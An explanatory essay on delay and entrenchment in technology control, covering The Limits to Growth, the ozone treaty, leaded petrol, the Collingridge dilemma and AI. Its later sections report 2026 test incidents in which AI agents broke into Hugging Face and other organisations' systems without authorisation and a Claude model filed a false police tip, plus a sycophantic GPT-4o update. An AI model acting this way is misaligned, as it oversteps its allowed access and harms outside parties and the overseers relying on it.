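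The main example in *The Limits to Growth* is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield seeds together with fertilisers and pesticides. In Mexico, where it began, agricultural output grew by 5 percent a year between 1940 and 1960. But 3 percent of the farms accounted for 80 percent of the increase, and between 1950 and 1960 the average landless labourer's work fell from 194 days a year to 100. *The Limits to Growth* does not treat the seeds as a failure. It recommends asking three questions before adopting any technology widely: what side effects it would have, what social changes it would require and how long those would take, and which limit growth would meet next if the technology removed the present one.

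Their claim that institutions almost never anticipate problems rested on examples rather than a survey of cases, and the ozone layer soon provided a partial exception. Ozone in the upper atmosphere filters out harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up and destroy the ozone.

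| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| About 2000 | Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica reach their peak |
| About 2040 to 2066 | Ozone expected to return to its 1980 level, last of all over Antarctica |

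The aerosol bans were based on a theory. Along with falling sales of spray cans, they helped stop the growth of CFC production for several years, so the air contained less of these chemicals when the ozone hole appeared than it otherwise would have. Early action like this can help a lot even when it is incomplete, because slower growth means fewer doublings during the remaining delay.

*Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* calls the ozone hole a textbook example of an unexpected and sudden crossing of an environmental boundary, and a prominent example of a speedy human response. If the ozone loss began around 1980, the perception delay was about five years. The response delay, from the 1985 report to the 1987 treaty, was only two years. The treaty at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments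 tightened it into a full phase-out within a few years.

Results have come far more slowly. By November 2026, governments had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. But the amount already in the air is falling slowly, because some CFCs last for a century. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, reports that the level over Antarctica has fallen by only about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment that WMO cites projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty. A new full assessment, which NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists for release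 at the end of 2026, may revise these dates.

A single year's data is weak evidence of progress on this scale. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, announced in November that the 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, had enlarged the hole, so an observer with no other data might have wrongly concluded that the treaty was failing. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

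The expected recovery date has also moved. In 2006 scientists expected ozone-depleting chemicals to return to their pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 the estimate was 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to revised calculations and partly to larger emissions than expected. Some of these emissions come from feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The treaty exempted feedstocks on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would fall. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the typical leak at 3.6 percent and found that production had risen. They estimate that if nothing changes, ozone outside the polar regions will recover about seven years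 later than planned. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts full recovery at around 2073 on the same calculation.

In another case, monitoring detected emissions of a banned CFC sooner. The emissions probably came from unreported production. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that their effect on ozone had so far been very small, and attributed this to a monitoring network able to detect small changes. If the CFC had gone into foam, which releases it slowly, and production took another ten years to end, the ozone hole's recovery would be delayed by about two years.

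The world did overshoot, and an ozone hole will keep forming each year for decades. But countries stopped adding to the stock of CFCs in the atmosphere while the damage was still limited, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. This was partly luck, because few companies made CFCs, substitutes existed for most uses, and the ozone layer recovers once the chemicals are gone. Cod populations and eroded hillsides may not recover even after the cause of the damage is removed.

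### Do prices and technology respond first?

Many economists thought that *The Limits to Growth* had left out the quickest balancing loops, which work through prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it or switch to something else, and mining companies dig poorer ores and develop better methods. This response doesn't require any official to notice a limit, and it starts long before the metal runs out.

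William Nordhaus made this case in 1973 in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data*, a critique of Forrester's world model, the prototype for the one in *The Limits to Growth*. He objected that Forrester had not drawn the model's relationships from data, and showed that its gloomy results depended on leaving out continuing technical progress and the substitution of one resource for another. In the same year, Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda, Keith Pavitt and colleagues at the University of Sussex published a critique of *The Limits to Growth* itself. They ran the book's model with technology that improved every year, and found that this could postpone collapse indefinitely if the improvements kept pace with growth.

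The 1972 team had also tried technology, but mostly as one-time improvements. In one run, they cut the pollution from each unit of output to a quarter from 1975 onwards, and also assumed more plentiful resources and better harvests. Industry then grew to four times its size, and the pollution came back. The growth rule would predict this, since a fourfold improvement offsets only two doublings. Similarly, doubling the world's natural resources in a later version of the model let industry grow for 20 more years, close to the 19 years that Meadows and colleagues give as the average doubling time of world industrial output between 1930 and 2000.

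Continuing improvement, by contrast, can slow or stop the growth of pollution. If output grows by 4 percent a year and pollution per unit falls by 1 percent a year, total pollution grows by about 3 percent a year and doubles in roughly 23 years instead of 17. If pollution per unit falls by 4 percent a year, total pollution doesn't grow at all. So the two sides disagreed less about the mathematics of delay than about how fast technology could improve, and whether it could do so against every limit at once.

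In their thirty-year update, Meadows and colleagues replied that the model already includes technology and markets. Its markets move investment to where it is needed essentially without delay, and its technologies include birth control, resource substitution and higher-yield farming. Collapse remained the usual outcome even when they assumed the most effective technology that seemed possible. One reason they gave is that technology and markets serve whatever goals a society has, so a society that ignores the long term will develop technology without regard for it. The other is that every adjustment uses energy, labour and capital, which a society under pressure from several limits may not have. In one of their scenarios, a large programme of new technology works but arrives too late to prevent a gradual decline in welfare.

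This answers the charge that they forgot about markets. It doesn't settle how fast technology can improve, and the critics have been closer to right so far about mined resources. The update concedes that known reserves of oil and gas rose relative to production between 1970 and 2000 because of new discoveries and reappraisals. It also predicted that world oil production would peak, probably within a decade, but production was higher twenty years later than at publication.

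Pollution supports the overshoot argument better, because a price can signal a problem only with something that people buy and sell. Companies that released CFCs paid nothing for the ozone they destroyed, so the damage did not make CFCs more expensive. Technology did supply the substitutes, but scientists had to identify the limit and governments had to make companies respond to it.

The model can't show that societies will respond too late. The Limits to Growth (1972) says that none of its runs is a prediction, and that every run in which technology alone fails assumes that people let population and capital grow until some natural limit stops them. Combining the fourfold cuts in pollution and resource use with deliberate limits on births and investment did produce a stable future in the model. The criticism doesn't refute the conditional claim that growth, a limit and a long delay together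 produce an overshoot unless something slows the growth or moves the limit in time.

### Where AI does not fit the pattern

Applying the growth rule requires a value for the limit, L. The council knew that fish would die at 100 hectares, but nobody knows what level of AI capability or use is unsafe, or even what units to measure it in. A guess that is too low or too high can do harm. Suppose the delay equals one doubling time and the limit lies somewhere between 100 and 800 on some scale. To be safe in every case, people have to start acting at 50. If the limit is 800, they could have waited until 400, and they have given up three doublings of a technology that may have been doing a great deal of good. If they wait until 400 and the limit is 100, they end up at eight times the limit.

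The limit may also be a threshold. Scarce food slows a herd's growth before the pasture is bare, which is why the overshoots in Murphy's equation are fairly small at short delays. But an AI system that can almost help a novice build a weapon may cause no harm of that kind, and its successor may cause a lot. In that case, nothing slows growth before the threshold, and the worst-case figures apply. Many everyday harms may have no single limit, though. The harm from chatbots' bad medical advice presumably grows as more people rely on it, without suddenly becoming dangerous at some point.

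Pollution is also a poor model for AI capability, because capability is not itself a harm. Every ton of DDT that enters the sea adds to the same problem, but a more capable AI system may do more or less harm than its predecessor, depending on who can use it, what safeguards it has and whether it makes fewer mistakes. Harm doesn't necessarily double at the same rate as computing power or the number of users, so it would be wrong to use their doubling times in the rule. The rule works better with something people can count directly, such as fraud losses or the number of devices running a faulty model. Even then, improving safeguards can slow the growth of harm while use keeps rising, as critics of *The Limits to Growth* argued for pollution.

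Some AI harms almost stop once someone acts on them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct it for every user on the same day, whereas no government could remove the DDT already in the sea. If the company responds late, the added harm is limited to what happens before the correction, though that harm may be slow to repair. For example, people who followed bad investment advice may need years to rebuild their savings.

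## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and is it the same problem?

How easily people can change course after a late warning depends largely on what has been built around the technology by then. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is about this problem.

### An information problem and a power problem

Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the motor car, as Croy recounts. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen what cars would do to the air, the oil supply or social life. Later generations had no trouble listing the problems but found them very hard to fix. He called the first situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the second the "control horn".

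The prediction horn can apply even when somebody suspects a harm early, because Collingridge claimed that people can't know enough at that stage to justify restricting the technology. A councillor who wants money to clear a weed before any fish have died faces the same difficulty.

Money and power both make it difficult to control a technology late in its development. By the time a harm is clear, companies, workers and customers have a stake in the technology and will defend it. Collingridge wrote that by then "control has become costly and slow".

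### How a technology becomes entrenched

Technologies adapt to one another, so changing one eventually means changing many. Collingridge studied this in the case of lead in petrol and supervised a thesis on the subject by McEvoy (1979) at the University of Aston.

In the 1920s, fuel companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to prevent knocking, in which fuel explodes unevenly in the cylinder. Car makers could then build engines that compressed the fuel more and produced more power from it. Those engines needed knock-resistant petrol, and lead was the cheapest way for refineries to supply it. After a few decades, removing the lead meant changing refineries, engines and filling stations together.

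The dilemma's claim that harms are hard to predict early fits leaded petrol less well. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference in 1925 that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious diseases, and that the poisoning would develop too gradually for people to notice. Decades passed with little independent research. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, worked for the additive's manufacturer, and Genus and Stirling report that his findings determined a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge saw in this the general problem that a few experts can dominate a field and shield a technology from criticism. Waiting longer does not help if the people producing the evidence have reasons not to find harm.

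The case also shows that people can reverse an entrenched technology, although the change was slow and expensive, and another technology had to create demand for it. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, became standard on new American cars in the 1970s. Lead disabled them, so car makers needed unleaded fuel, as Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains. In 1979 Herbert Needleman began publishing a study of children's milk teeth. Mike Sutton's history of the campaign against leaded petrol reports that the children with more exposure to lead had an average IQ four points lower, and that the lead industry asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation. American refineries nonetheless adapted to a steep cut in permitted lead, a change that Kerr and Newell's *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* studies with data from 1971 to 1995. Europe did not complete its own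 phase-out until 2005.

Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competitors can become so intent on improving the same technology that they stop looking for alternatives. Correction is also harder for large-scale technologies, which have long lead times, big units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Seto and colleagues (2016) describe a similar process in energy, called "carbon lock-in", in which technologies, institutions and habits together hold back low-carbon alternatives.

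### The hedging circle

Collingridge's study of energy planning shows how planners can fail to notice a mistake. Power stations take years to build, so planners have to forecast demand for electricity years ahead. They think a shortage would be much worse than a surplus, so they guess high. The power company builds large stations to match the forecast and has plenty of electricity to sell. Households and factories adjust, for instance by installing electric heating, and demand rises towards the forecast. The planners conclude that they were right and use the same method again. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

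It makes expanding the existing system look like the cautious choice. If planners build too much, consumers seem to absorb the surplus eventually, whereas building too little would mean blackouts. Energy efficiency and small, varied sources of power look riskier. Genus and Stirling explain that this comparison is flawed because it assumes demand is independent of supply, when the extra supply has helped to create it.

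This is worse than a long perception delay. A planner who waits for unused power stations to reveal the mistake may wait for ever, because acting on the forecast removes the evidence against it.

### Decisions that stay cheap to correct

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people can't prove a decision right in advance and can only find out where it was wrong. He therefore recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than trying to forecast better. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it quickly and cheaply. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

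In practice this favours small units, short lead times, and several competing technologies. When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, Collingridge preferred the option with the lowest fixed costs, because less money is lost if it fails. He also wanted monitoring and public debate to continue after a technology was established.

Suppose a power company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can start one large station now for £1,000 million, or build ten small ones as demand grows, at £130 million each. (The figures are invented.)

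| | One large station | Small stations |
|---|---|---|
| Demand grows by 1,000 megawatts | £1,000 million | £1,300 million |
| Demand grows by 300 megawatts | £1,000 million | £390 million |

The small stations cost the company £300 million more if the forecast is right and save it £610 million if demand grows by only 300 megawatts. If these are the only two possibilities, the small stations are cheaper on average when the chance of low growth is more than about one in three.

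Croy's main objection is that Collingridge had ruled out this kind of calculation. It requires a probability, and Collingridge held that people choosing a new technology act in ignorance, without reliable probabilities. But flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without estimating how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908, it was impossible to foresee air pollution or to estimate the cost of monitoring it. Flexibility can also cause delays, which matter in, for example, the search for a cure for AIDS.

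Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without predicting what will happen to it. That is true of the power stations, since a company can stop after three small ones but not three tenths of the way through a large one. But this doesn't tell the company whether the flexibility is worth £300 million. Croy makes a more modest proposal, which seems right, that when people know very little, they should develop several alternatives and make sure some are easy to correct.

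### A delay and a rising price

Delay is the time people take to learn of a harm or act on it, while entrenchment is how hard it has become to change course by then. Either can occur without the other. A software fault may go unnoticed for years and then take an afternoon to fix. People learn of road deaths almost at once, but no large city could give up cars quickly.

A simple model shows how they combine. Suppose that a technology's harmful effects emerge gradually, with half of the remaining ones appearing every three years. The cost of changing the technology starts at £1 million and doubles every three years as people come to depend on it.

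| Years in use | Effects unknown, no perception delay | Effects unknown, three-year perception delay | Cost of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | £1 million |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | £2 million |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | £4 million |
| 9 | 13% | 25% | £8 million |
| 12 | 6% | 13% | £16 million |

Uncertainty falls over time, while the cost of change rises. The perception delay postpones the fall in uncertainty by three years but doesn't postpone the rise in cost. A government that waits until it knows roughly three quarters of the effects would act in year 6 without the delay, at a cost of £4 million, and in year 9 with it, at a cost of £8 million. In general, a perception delay P multiplies the cost by 2^(P/e), where e is the time the cost takes to double.

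The dilemma would remain even without the delay. In year 0 the government could change the technology for £1 million, but even perfect monitoring could not detect effects that had not happened yet.

Collingridge's remedy instead slows the rise in the cost of change. If that cost doubled every twelve years, acting in year 9 would cost £1.7 million instead of £8 million, and the three-year delay would account for only about £0.3 million of that. But the delay would allow just as much harm as before, so people would still need to notice the harm quickly.

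Real costs don't rise this smoothly. They can jump when a company signs a long contract and fall when somebody invents a substitute. Entrenchment also lengthens the response and delivery delays, because investors resist change and installed equipment takes time to replace. This is the "slow" part of Collingridge's "costly and slow", so delay is part of the control horn, but not all of it.

### Is the dilemma only the pacing problem?

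Writers on law and technology often discuss the pacing problem, law's tendency to fall behind technical change. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) edited a book about it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In the introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules. Officials draft them for the information technology of the day, then companies change their practices in ways the wording doesn't cover. Askland thinks this matters because judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts, and they can't do that well when they misunderstand the facts.

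Adam Thierer (2018) argues in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* that the dilemma is in a sense "simply a restatement of the pacing problem". But he says the dilemma puts more emphasis on how quickly people adopt new tools, and that it implies a solution, which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are still new.

The two ideas overlap when a technology spreads so fast that people depend on it before any law is ready. But Collingridge's own cases suggest that they are different problems. He counts long lead times as a sign that a technology is hard to correct, as with nuclear power stations, which take years to plan and build. Refineries added lead to petrol for half a century. Legislators had plenty of time to catch up with both. Askland's privacy rules fail for nearly the opposite reason, because companies can change their practices too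 easily for the rules to keep constraining them.

A parliament that could pass any law in a day would have largely solved the pacing problem. It would still face the problem shown in the table above, with no knowledge in year 0 and a bill of £8 million in year 9.

Thierer's second point applies more to many people who cite the dilemma than to Collingridge himself. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, for example, uses similar reasoning to argue for managing technologies "upstream", before they are entrenched. Collingridge doubted that anyone could foresee enough to choose the right controls that early. He drew instead on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who defended "muddling through" by small steps and mutual adjustment. Thierer also concludes that society will "muddle through", as it has before.

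Thierer and Collingridge differ over what muddling through requires. Thierer relies on people's record of adapting to new technology. Collingridge thought people could keep correcting their mistakes only if they avoided choices too large to make in small steps. Leaded petrol gives both some support, since society did adapt, but only after several generations of children had breathed in the lead.

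Another objection is that describing technology and law as being in a race assumes that technology advances under its own momentum. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) traces part of the worry about pacing to this belief, called technological determinism. The objection is fair against anyone who thinks the speed of change is fixed, because companies and governments decide how much to spend and when to release a product. It doesn't apply well to Collingridge, who wrote about how people could make technology easier to control.

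### How much can people know early?

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions in the dilemma in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*: a technology has distinct early and late stages, knowledge of its effects comes late, and the power to shape it fades. They object that Collingridge was vague about what counts as early or late. They also think he viewed technology from the outside, as something politicians steer, and so overlooked the researchers and engineers who make choices from within.

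Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, expands on the reply to the dilemma's claim that a technology's effects are hard to predict early. People can examine what researchers intend to make and what it could do, without predicting exactly how society will use it. Most new technologies also build on older ones whose problems are already familiar. Croy similarly argues that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

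This works well for some harms and badly for others. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so an early inquiry into leaded petrol could draw on that knowledge. CFCs seemed safe because they were neither toxic nor flammable, and no one studying earlier refrigerants would have learned that chlorine could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

Edward Parson, the law professor who wrote *Social Control of Technological Risks*, builds this difference into an account of how societies have escaped the dilemma in practice. They have done best, he argues, with three types of risk:

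- New technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A new engine may be unlike any other, but scientists already understand its exhaust gases.
- Complex systems with precaution built in. Nobody can calculate every way in which an airliner or a reactor might fail, but a few competent organisations run them, with several layers of protection.
- Risks from research itself, as in early experiments on recombinant DNA. Knowledge was very poor, but public funders and a small community of scientists could pause the work.

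Parson's most striking example is nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of the dilemma. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people at the time and is projected to cause 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Parson compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone from pollution by coal-fired power stations in the United States.

This is good evidence that people can manage a technology safely even when they understand it poorly at first. But it doesn't address Collingridge's complaint that nuclear power is inflexible, because a safe power station can still be an expensive mistake that takes decades to undo. Parson also concedes that a low death toll over a few decades can't prove that the risk of a rare catastrophe is under control, and that regulating late works only where nature can recover from the damage.

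Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, especially his case for openness and small steps. But they also think he failed to explain who should count as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful companies and officials. Small steps may also be too slow for a problem such as climate change, which seems to demand large and urgent ones. Liebert and Schmidt worry that people who applied his criteria strictly might never develop anything new.

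### Can people still reverse AI?

Parson lists AI among the technologies that are hardest to manage because their boundaries are so unclear. "AI" covers many activities that do harm in different ways, so a single control for all of them is likely to cover too much or too little. These activities also differ in how reversible they are.

A model that runs on its developer's servers can come close to Collingridge's ideal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users noticed at once, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later.

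Removing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model or built their routines around it, and they complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Both withdrawals were technically simple, but the August one was a loss for many more people.

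In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to copy and modify, which meant it could no longer withdraw the model. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data. The response was unusually fast and could affect the company's service, but a similar order could not have recalled the copies of R1 on other people's computers. Open release therefore makes a developer's mistakes harder to correct. But it can help customers correct their own, because a business with its own copy does not depend on one supplier. Collingridge valued that kind of flexibility.

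*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) argues that by the time anyone formally identifies a fault in an AI system, developers have gone through several generations of models and built the weakness into society's infrastructure. Rapid replacement could equally help, because each new generation gives developers a chance to remove the fault, but that depends on whether they know about it and whether the new model inherits it. Frequent replacement keeps any one model from becoming entrenched, but it does not stop people from depending on AI in general.

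Business dependence is not always permanent either. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive said too much cost-cutting had hurt service, and the company began recruiting people again. Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. Going back would be much harder if AI had done a skilled job for fifteen years and nobody had trained for it.

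Investment in AI resembles the hedging circle in some respects. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Energy planners reasoned the same way about power stations. A company with spare computing capacity has a reason to put AI into more of its products, and the resulting use can seem to confirm the demand forecast. The comparison has limits, because many customers want AI for their own reasons. A data centre can also run a safer model as easily as a faulty one, so the investment entrenches heavy use of AI more than any particular system.

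Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that governments make the dilemma worse when they treat AI as a contest for security and economic advantage. They then judge risks by what would help them against their rivals, and they learn less from one another's rules. If Shen is right, the table above is too optimistic about year 0, because a government that fears falling behind may see any restriction as a serious disadvantage even before businesses depend on the technology.

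## How long does it take to notice that an AI system is causing harm?

If a technology gets harder to change over time, it matters how long people take to notice its problems. For AI, some of the best evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published dated accounts of harm their own systems had done during tests. The perception delays in these accounts range from nine days to as much as eight months. Slower harms, such as lost jobs or poorer learning at school, leave no such record. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers still disagree about whether some of them are happening.

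### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | The behaviour that led to the break-in first appears in OpenAI's research environment |
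| About 26 May | One internal team observes some of it |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off; staff investigate and decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage; OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
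| 19 July | A further alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's perception delay was nine days if measured from the break-in, and 73 days if measured from 8 May. The longer figure is fairer if the aim is to prevent harm, because somebody needed to notice the change in behaviour in May, but the shorter one better measures how long the company was unaware of serious damage to someone else.

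It is also debatable when the delay ended. One team saw part of the problem after 18 days, but a perception delay lasts until those who could act recognise what is happening. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was in early July. The staff who investigated on 27 June saw the activity and could have recommended stopping the test, but they misjudged what the activity could lead to. As a result, an alert that arrived within a day of the intrusion it concerned did not shorten the delay.

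OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Responding earlier would have been harder than it now looks, because staff in June did not know that a break-in would follow two weeks later, and an unusual event is less surprising in a security test than elsewhere.

Nine days would be very quick for a government, but the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several of them. The attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI understood what had happened.

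Published accounts differ slightly on the dates, but not enough to change the overall timeline much. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference on 5 August. He gives 16 July for OpenAI's first enquiry to Hugging Face and 4 July for the clean-up after the outage. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July for the enquiry and 5 to 6 July for the clean-up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, which is correct if the week is counted from the end of the attack.

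### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing records of past security tests on 23 July. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

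The earliest incident had therefore gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April it happened. Once someone started looking, finding it took about a day.

This first review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explained in September that the review covered about 141,000 test runs but overlooked a set of records in which the models also had internet access. Staff found these records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

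Anthropic already knew about all four cases when it began its search of 481 million transcripts, according to its own account and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead reports that the search was needed to find them. Finding the January case required a complete list of the tests that might have gone wrong, not enormous computing power. Anthropic needed the huge search to be reasonably confident that there was no fifth case.

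A smaller case took longer than the break-in to come to light. On 18 July a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. Two days later Anthropic described the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The warning came 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months than to the two-month delay the police complained of. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not mislead any detectives.

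### The delays compared

The table compares the cases. In the row for behaviour at OpenAI in May, the disclosure date is 5 August because, as Forlini reports, the company revealed then that the trouble had started in May.

| Case | Onset (2026) | Developer recognises it | Public disclosure | Time to recognise | Further time to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early behaviour | 8 May | About 26 May, one team only | 5 August | 18 days | 71 days |
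| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, earliest of three incidents | April | 24 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October | Up to 81 days | At least 2 days |

The companies took much longer to notice the break-in and Anthropic's four test incidents than to disclose them afterwards. The public would have learned of the April incident six days sooner if Anthropic had published its July findings the day it made them, and could have learned of it months sooner if Anthropic had been checking its tests every week.

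The disclosure figures probably make the companies look better than they are, because the table omits incidents that a developer has recognised but told nobody about. In the row for OpenAI's early behaviour, one team knew something for 71 days before outsiders did, so other incidents may still be undisclosed.

### Harms that show up only in statistics

Unlike a break-in, the slow closing of a labour market to young people has no specific date, and researchers have to infer the harm from figures that many other things affect.

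In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, Stanford University researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published their first study, which reported a relative fall of 13 percent in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could do a large share of the tasks. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), they found that employment in this group was 19 percent below that of their peers.

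*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

These two French findings are compatible because hiring is only one of the flows that change the number of people employed. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, and each year 100 leave and it hires 100 replacements, 30 of them young. If AI leads it to hire 20 percent fewer young people, it hires 24 instead of 30. That is a serious change for people leaving university, but the company's headcount falls by only 0.6 percent in a year. Anyone watching headcount alone would take several years to notice.

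By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Youth hiring had fallen in Canada too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A fall in exposed jobs is weak evidence by itself that AI is the cause. If hiring drops by 10 percent in exposed jobs and by 8 percent in the others, AI can probably explain only the 2-point difference, and a weak economy may explain the rest.

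The three findings could all be true, since countries differ in how quickly companies adopt AI and how easily they can dismiss people. But the findings make it impossible to state a single perception delay. If AI began reducing young people's job prospects soon after ChatGPT appeared, the first strong evidence came almost three years later, and the delay hasn't ended for anyone who finds that evidence unconvincing. If something else reduced those prospects, there was no AI harm to notice.

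### Why job statistics miss changes in tasks

Liu's point that employment statistics miss changes in a warehouse worker's tasks applies just as well to office work.

Suppose a law firm employs 50 paralegals, who each spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents. The firm brings in an AI system that cuts drafting to 4 hours, and the paralegals spend the 16 hours saved checking the system's work. Two fifths of their work has changed, but a labour survey would still record 50 full-time paralegals on the same pay.

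For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined a survey of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of earnings and hours. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8 percent of the workers, but the researchers found no significant effect on recorded earnings or hours.

A change in tasks is not necessarily a harm, and some paralegals may be glad to do less drafting. But if checking is duller than drafting, or if new recruits no longer learn to draft, employment figures will not reflect the harm until people resign or the firm stops replacing them, years after the tasks changed.

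### Learning in schools

Little of the research on AI in schools can show whether AI helps or harms. Of the 1,686 papers a Stanford review found, only 52, or about 3 percent, could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026).

Harm is hard to detect partly for practical reasons. If pupils who use chatbots get worse marks, the chatbots may be holding them back, or struggling pupils may be more likely to use chatbots. To tell which, researchers usually need to compare similar groups of pupils with and without the tool. This takes much longer than asking teachers what they think, because researchers must persuade schools to take part and then give the pupils time to learn.

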